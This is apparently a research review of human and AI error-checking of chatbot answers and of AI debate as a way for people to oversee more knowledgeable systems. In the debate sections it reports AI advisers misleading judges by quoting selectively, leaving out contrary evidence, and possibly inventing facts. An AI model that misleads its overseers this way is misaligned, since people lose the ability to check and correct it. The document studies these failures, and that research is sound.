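The AI researchers caught 37% of the errors that GPs confirmed, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%. The professionals may have done worst because they could rely on memory instead of looking things up. But the groups read different sets of passages, so the ranking is uncertain.

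Ratings of whole answers were even less informative. Most of the longer answers that every first reviewer rated fully accurate contained at least one passage with an error.

The 21% figure is a little unfair to the first reviewers. Their guidelines told them not to check references and didn't ask them to flag missing information, but the errors the adjudicators confirmed included bad references and omissions. Most of the errors also took medical knowledge to spot, so the study provides little evidence about contradictions. A few needed only reasoning, as in an example from the guidelines where an answer's freezing times for killing a parasite in pork got longer as the freezer got colder.

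### Being shown where to look

The GPs first judged a single highlighted passage, which came with a note that some reviewers had noticed issues with it. They then read the comments from the first reviewers or GPT-5 and could change their minds.

| GP's first judgment | Share of judgments | Changed to "error" after the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 65% | Not asked |
| Can't judge without research | 12% | All but two passages |
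| No error | 22% | About a third |

In the end, 85% of the GPs' verdicts were "error", so they had found about three-quarters of these errors before anyone told them what was supposedly wrong. The medical professionals who read whole answers caught only 12%. The two groups were made up of different people, but much of the gap is probably due to the GPs having only one passage to search.

The note about other reviewers could also have made the GPs stricter. Cecil and Freedman included only passages that someone had suspected, so they couldn't measure how often a GP would find fault with a sound one.

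The comments sometimes helped reviewers recognize real errors. One answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A GP saw nothing wrong until reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis doesn't usually cause them. The GP then agreed, explaining that the disease occurs too far along the gut to affect absorption.

Other changes are weaker evidence. When GPs said they couldn't judge a passage without research, they nearly always called it an error after reading a comment. But they were told in the question to assume that the comments were correct, so their verdicts don't confirm that the comments were right. They were also told that previous reviewers had researched the passage, although GPT-5 had written about half of the comments.

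This problem doesn't overturn the main result. Even if every verdict that changed after the comments was wrong, and the first reviewers had flagged none of those passages, their catch rate would rise only from 21% to about 27%.

Other researchers have used a model's suggestions to find errors missing from an answer key. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked a model to suggest as many errors as possible in news summaries. They checked the suggestions themselves, and the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that an earlier project had labelled consistent, 128 contained an error. The researchers discarded 181 examples in which they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right.

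### Expert knowledge and published evidence

The two kinds of adjudicator in the medical study gave the same verdict 73% of the time. When they differed, the GP was usually the one who saw an error. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares their verdicts on passages GPT-5 had flagged with their verdicts on the other passages, most of which a first reviewer had flagged.

| Suspect passages | GPs called it an error | Fact-checkers called it an error |
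|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5 (592) | 90% | 87% |
| Not flagged by GPT-5 (242) | 71% | 48% |

Cecil and Freedman suggest two explanations for the difference in the second row. The GPs may have recognised subtle medical problems that fact-checkers couldn't find in published sources. Or the first reviewers' comments may have swayed the GPs more, since the fact-checkers had to find evidence before their final verdict.

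Published evidence can also mislead reviewers. One chatbot answer listed long-term fatigue and dizziness as possible effects of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in teenagers. A fact-checker found neither symptom on the websites of major hospitals and concluded that the chatbot had made up the complication, but a GP said it was real.

Adjudicators could also agree on a verdict for different reasons. For example, one answer said people with cystic fibrosis typically need two to three times the standard calories. The fact-checker found a source saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more than others. The GP thought many children did need two to three times as much, but called the passage wrong because of its other mistakes.

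Even GPs rarely confirmed each other's verdicts that a passage was sound. Of 114 passages that two GPs judged, both found an error in 90, both cleared 2, and they disagreed on 22. So when one GP cleared a passage, the other also cleared it only about 15% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

### Native speakers checking one another

In *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from four countries marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot answers, such as stories and advice. They also checked each other's marks and those made by two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The table shows how often reviewers accepted marks from each source.

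| Country and language of the answer | Another person's marks | Gemini 3 Pro's marks | GPT-5.1's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| South Korea, Korean | 79% | 91% | 92% |
| South Korea, English | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| Indonesia, English | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Bangladesh, English | 73% | 88% | 87% |

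In every setting, people accepted the models' marks more often than those of a fellow native speaker. The errors people marked tended to be more debatable, so this doesn't mean that the models were better reviewers. In one story set in Indonesia, for instance, the scent of jasmine signalled peace, whereas many Indonesians associate it with spirits and death. Errors that needed this kind of interpretation made up 47% of the confirmed errors that people found, compared with 39% for Gemini and 24% for GPT-5.1.

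The settings fit this explanation fairly well. American reviewers accepted the fewest human marks, and 70% of the confirmed errors that people found in American answers depended on interpretation. Bengali reviewers accepted the most, and the share in Bengali answers was 36%.

Reviewers may also have accepted some of the models' marks because the explanations sounded convincing. The acceptance rates can't separate these possibilities, because no one independently checked which marks were right.

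The models were still a poor substitute for native speakers. When the researchers later tested ten other models on the confirmed errors people had found, the best caught only 48%.

### Looking again, new eyes and argument

A label can change because another person reads the text, because someone points to a particular part of it, or because reviewers argue. The medical study provides evidence about the first two. Its first reviewers worked separately, so the 402 passages they disagreed on show what more readers can add without prompting. The GPs' judgments before and after they saw the comments show the effect of being told what might be wrong, although some of the changes may have come from looking at the passages a second time.

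Rereading alone can make a large difference. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of news. The translators later reviewed marks without knowing whether they were their own, another translator's or a program's. They could delete, change or add marks.

| Language pair and source of marks | Deleted per 100 marks | Added per 100 marks | Marks afterwards |
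|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, own | 11 | 30 | 119 |
| Chinese–English, another translator's | 25 | 59 | 134 |
| English–German, own | 10 | 41 | 131 |
| English–German, another translator's | 21 | 55 | 134 |

The last column is approximate because the paper averages the percentages over translators. In English–German, translators who reread their own work added almost as many marks overall as those who reviewed someone else's. Having a different reviewer made more difference in Chinese–English, but even there more than half of the net increase in marks could have come from rereading.

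The extra marks seem to include real errors, since reviewing also increased agreement between translators who hadn't seen each other's work. But the translators were experts who do this work regularly. Lay reviewers may gain less from a second look if they lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or more if they were careless the first time.

The programs had marked far fewer errors than people had, so translators added about two new marks for each one the programs had made. They ended up with roughly as many marks as translators who started from nothing, but in nearly every comparison their marks agreed better with those that other translators had reviewed twice.

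None of these designs isolates the effect of argument. The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study argued, but they also looked at the items again and knew that someone disagreed with them. Schaekermann and colleagues' 2018 experiment comes closer. Exchanging reasons clearly made its workers more accurate, while rereading or seeing who disagreed did not.

### Accepting false errors

To test whether reviewers accept too many suggestions, Riley and colleagues added false errors by randomly marking one or two words as a major error in places where none of three translators had found anything wrong. Translators reviewing the marks left 13% of these false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. The median translator kept 9% in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German.

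These rates come from one document in each language pair. A plausible false error mark with a persuasive explanation would probably fool more people than a random one, and lay reviewers might find it harder to reject than professionals did.

The consequences depend on how many of the suggestions are right. Chen and colleagues' tool for long reasoning traces was right about only 31 of every 100 sentences it flagged. If a reviewer accepted all 31 correct flags and 13% to 25% of the false ones, 22% to 36% of the errors she accepted would be false. If 90 of the 100 suggestions were right, at most 3% would be false.

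Related studies have examined whether people rely too heavily on an AI system's judgment, though most concern its answers or verdicts rather than errors it suggests. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgment of a sentence, with its evidence and reasoning, did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. Showing two contrasting judgments seemed to reduce the problem. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people given a language model's explanations accepted more AI answers and missed more errors than people who had only the source document.

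*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two leading answers on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance.

Explanations don't always cause over-reliance. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adding an explanation to a wrong verdict did not make people rely on it more. Participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

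This is a reason to show a second reviewer the evidence along with the suggested error. For a self-contradiction, the evidence is just the two conflicting statements. Researchers could also mix in suggested errors that they know are not real errors, as Riley and colleagues did, to identify reviewers who accept nearly everything.

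## Judging AI debates alone, by vote and after discussion

People who see only one model's view of an answer may accept it too readily. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't find an error alone would recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out.

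Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with lay judges and had some of them discuss the debate afterwards. Judges chose which of two statements about science or technology was correct, but didn't have to find or explain an error in either side's argument.

### Two debaters or one adviser

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One defended the true statement and the other the false one, for three rounds of up to 100 words each. They wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the next round.

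In the single-adviser condition, which the researchers call consultancy, one copy defended its assigned statement while the judge asked it questions. By design, the adviser gets the false statement as often as the true one, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right about half the time.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through the site Prolific and kept 507 after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished very quickly. The groups in their tables, however, add up to 493. Each person saw one debate or questioned one adviser, and was told not to look anything up.

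Before the debate, participants chose between two general statements about the topic. The researchers call those who chose the true one "grounded" and the others "erroneous". They removed people at random from the larger group where necessary to keep the two roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between the two specific statements that the debaters would defend, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered the same question again after the debate, so the researchers could count how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled.

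### A debate about supersonic aircraft

On one of the ten topics, the general question was whether people have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. The specific statements were about American policy in the 1970s:

- True: the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which significantly limited an existing market.
- False: the United States paid for exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight, then changed its priorities after deciding it wasn't viable.

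Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably prefer the false statement, since there would have been nothing to ban.

In the first round, the debater with the true statement wrote that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that a 1973 ban "directly constrained a functioning market". The other debater wrote that research had shown supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Unless a judge already knows about Concorde, they have to guess which debater is making things up.

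A careful reader might also notice a real flaw in the argument for the right answer, which is that the ban came three years before the service it supposedly constrained. The false statement also has some truth in it, because the American government funded work on a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Carro and colleagues drew the true statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked the pairs. Some of the "wrong" judgments may therefore have been reasonable.

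### What the debates changed

| What participants saw | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Single adviser (80 people) | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). The single adviser changed more minds than the debate did (34 out of 80, compared with 23 out of 92), but it misled about as many people as it corrected. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73.

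After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way, which is better evidence for debate than the final score. Getting 53 out of 92 right is not clearly better than tossing a coin, and the difference between the final scores for the debate and the single adviser is small enough to be chance. Participants started below 50%, probably because the researchers had written the false statements to be plausible and to fit a common misconception.

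People who began with the false general belief improved most, from 9 right out of 45 to 20, while the others went from 29 right out of 47 to 33. Neither group's improvement in this 2026 study was significant on its own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), which compared debate with a single adviser, found the opposite pattern. On claims about COVID-19, debate helped people with mainstream beliefs by up to 15.2%, but sceptics by only 4.7%. People may hold firmer opinions about COVID-19 than about supersonic aircraft, which would make mistaken ones harder to correct.

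Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered about the debate they had read. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, since the true difference could be more than 13 points either way. The test was also fairly easy, because anyone who learns that Concorde flew can reject most claims that assume it didn't.

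### Following a model that is usually right

An ordinary chatbot is usually right, so an adviser that defends falsehoods half the time represents it poorly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the answers of a model that was right 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

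The model's direct answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 times in all, but people still answered 72 of these questions correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Questioning a model can therefore expose an error in its first answer, but people managed this for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

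Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the overall difference (73% compared with 69%) could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help, and both groups were 73% or 74% accurate, about the same as the model.

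On average, participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of participants who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, since participants already expected the model to be right.

That is plausible, but some wrong answers may look better the more one reads about them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see how people's views of the same wrong answers change when they research the question without seeing the model's output. Ten other people worked without the model and were right 73% of the time. That group is too small to settle the matter, but its results give no sign that seeing the model's answers made people less accurate overall.

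### Why judges of earlier debates chose wrongly

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, looked more closely at why people misjudge AI arguments. Their 21 judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after questioning a single adviser, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

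The researchers read through all 161 wrong judgments, out of 953, and labelled their causes. One judgment could have several.

| Cause | Wrong judgments of debates | Wrong judgments with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get the key evidence out of the adviser | Not applicable | 74% |
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The side with the right answer didn't properly answer its opponent | 26% | Not applicable |
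| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or overlooked key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge believed the adviser without plausible evidence | Not applicable | 14% |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% | 4% |

Judges' own faulty logic was rare, with perhaps five cases. This may be partly because the task depended more on evidence than on deduction. Inattention was a bigger problem and contributed to a quarter of the wrong judgments of debates.

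When a single adviser misled a judge, it was usually by quoting passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leaving out those that disproved it. Lay reviewers checking a model's reasoning also find gaps harder to spot than contradictions. A debate can help because the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage, but in two-thirds of the wrong judgments, the debater with the right answer chose poor passages to quote.

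The genuine quotations probably explain much of the difference between 88% in this study and 57.6% in the 2026 study. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Claude's debaters had no such system, so a judge could not confirm that Concorde existed. The 2024 judges had also completed training and a selection test.

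### Talking after the debate

In the 2026 study, 127 people read a debate, answered alone, and then joined a text chat in groups of two to four. A researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Each person then answered again privately, and the group didn't have to agree.

| Stage | People right, of 127 | Accuracy | Average confidence |
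|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 66 | 51.97% | 56 |
| After the debate, before the chat | 80 | 62.99% | 66 |
| After the chat | 79 | 62.20% | 71 |

Only 13 people changed their answer during the chat. Seven of the 80 who had been right switched to the wrong statement, and six of the 47 who had been wrong switched to the right one. Nine of the 13 had started with the true general belief, and of those, five switched to the wrong statement and four to the right one. The other four people split evenly. Average confidence still went up.

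People became more accurate after discussion when they looked for machine-written paragraphs and when they worked on a logic puzzle. If the 13 changes are independent, the true effect of the chat here could plausibly range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 5. A modest benefit is possible, but a gain as large as the 9 points in the chat study of machine-written text is unlikely.

One reason may be that members had little to offer each other. In the logic puzzle, anyone can check the argument for turning over a card. In the AI debates, the debaters had already made the case for both sides. Nobody could look anything up, so if one member remembered Concorde, the others had to take her word for it.

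Carro and colleagues publish no transcripts or analysis of what the human groups said, so readers can't check this explanation or tell whether anyone pointed out a contradiction in a debater's argument. The researchers also don't report whether the people who changed their minds had been outnumbered, which would help to distinguish persuasion from conformity.

Another 105 people each had a similar exchange with two language models, one arguing for each statement. The researchers didn't tell them what they were talking to. Nine people switched to the right statement and six to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

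### What a vote adds

The results for simulated majority votes look much better. The researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out each group's majority from the answers its members gave before any discussion began. These majorities were right 43.06% of the time before the debate and 62.50% after it.

A weighted vote adds up the judges' confidence on each side, so one person who is 90% confident outweighs two who are each 40% confident. Weighted votes went from 45.83% right to 65.28%. The final figure is 47 of 72 groups, two more than with a simple majority.

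Both gains of 19 points include the effect of reading the debate, so they don't measure what voting adds. Voting also makes the debate's effect look larger. The same 216 people improved by only 13 points when scored individually. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that their majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The researchers drew their groups of three from 324 people, who were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. Given these figures, the formula predicts that majority votes in groups of three would be right 47.7% of the time before the debate and 62.8% after it. The actual majorities did somewhat worse than predicted before the debate, possibly by chance, and almost exactly as predicted after it. Voting therefore seems to have added about four percentage points to the judges' accuracy after the debate.

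The 19-point gain from voting shouldn't be compared with the 1-point loss from talking, because the loss covers only the chat. The final scores aren't directly comparable either, since 62.50% is a share of groups and 62.20% is a share of individuals. With only 72 groups, the true figure for majority voting could also be anywhere from about 51% to 74%. A fairer test would compare the majority answer in each group that actually talked before and after the chat. Carro and colleagues collected the answers needed for this but don't report the comparison.

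Until someone compares voting with discussion, the best argument for voting is that it is easier to run, since it needs no moderator and the judges don't have to be online at the same time.

Voting helps more when the judges are more accurate. When Khan and colleagues pooled their judges' answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy on debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The formula gives 96% for a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 88% of the time, so voting removes two-thirds of their errors. If each judge is right only 58.6% of the time, voting removes about a tenth of the errors.

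Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident people are right more often, as they were in the 2026 study. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in that analysis. But the chat raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, so a team that wants a weighted vote should probably collect confidence ratings before anyone talks.

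### Conformity in panels of language models

Carro and colleagues found signs of conformity only among language models acting as judges. In one setup, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and exchanged arguments about it. The instructions gave each copy either the true or the false general belief. Copies in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

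Being right didn't make outnumbered copies less likely to change their answer. Those with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance.

Requiring agreement also lowered the number of correct panels from 189 to 170 out of 386. About 16 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which may explain some of the drop. If the majority in every one of these panels had been right beforehand, they would account for most of the fall.

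Panels of seven that mixed five different models did better, and their members' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. These judges also had different invented identities, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the identities helped.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap*, also found that models in a debate often switch from right answers to wrong ones and tend to agree with each other. Accuracy could fall even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

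These results don't carry over directly to people. Three copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and the researchers told each copy what to believe. The people in the chat groups brought their own beliefs and were never asked to reach a joint decision.
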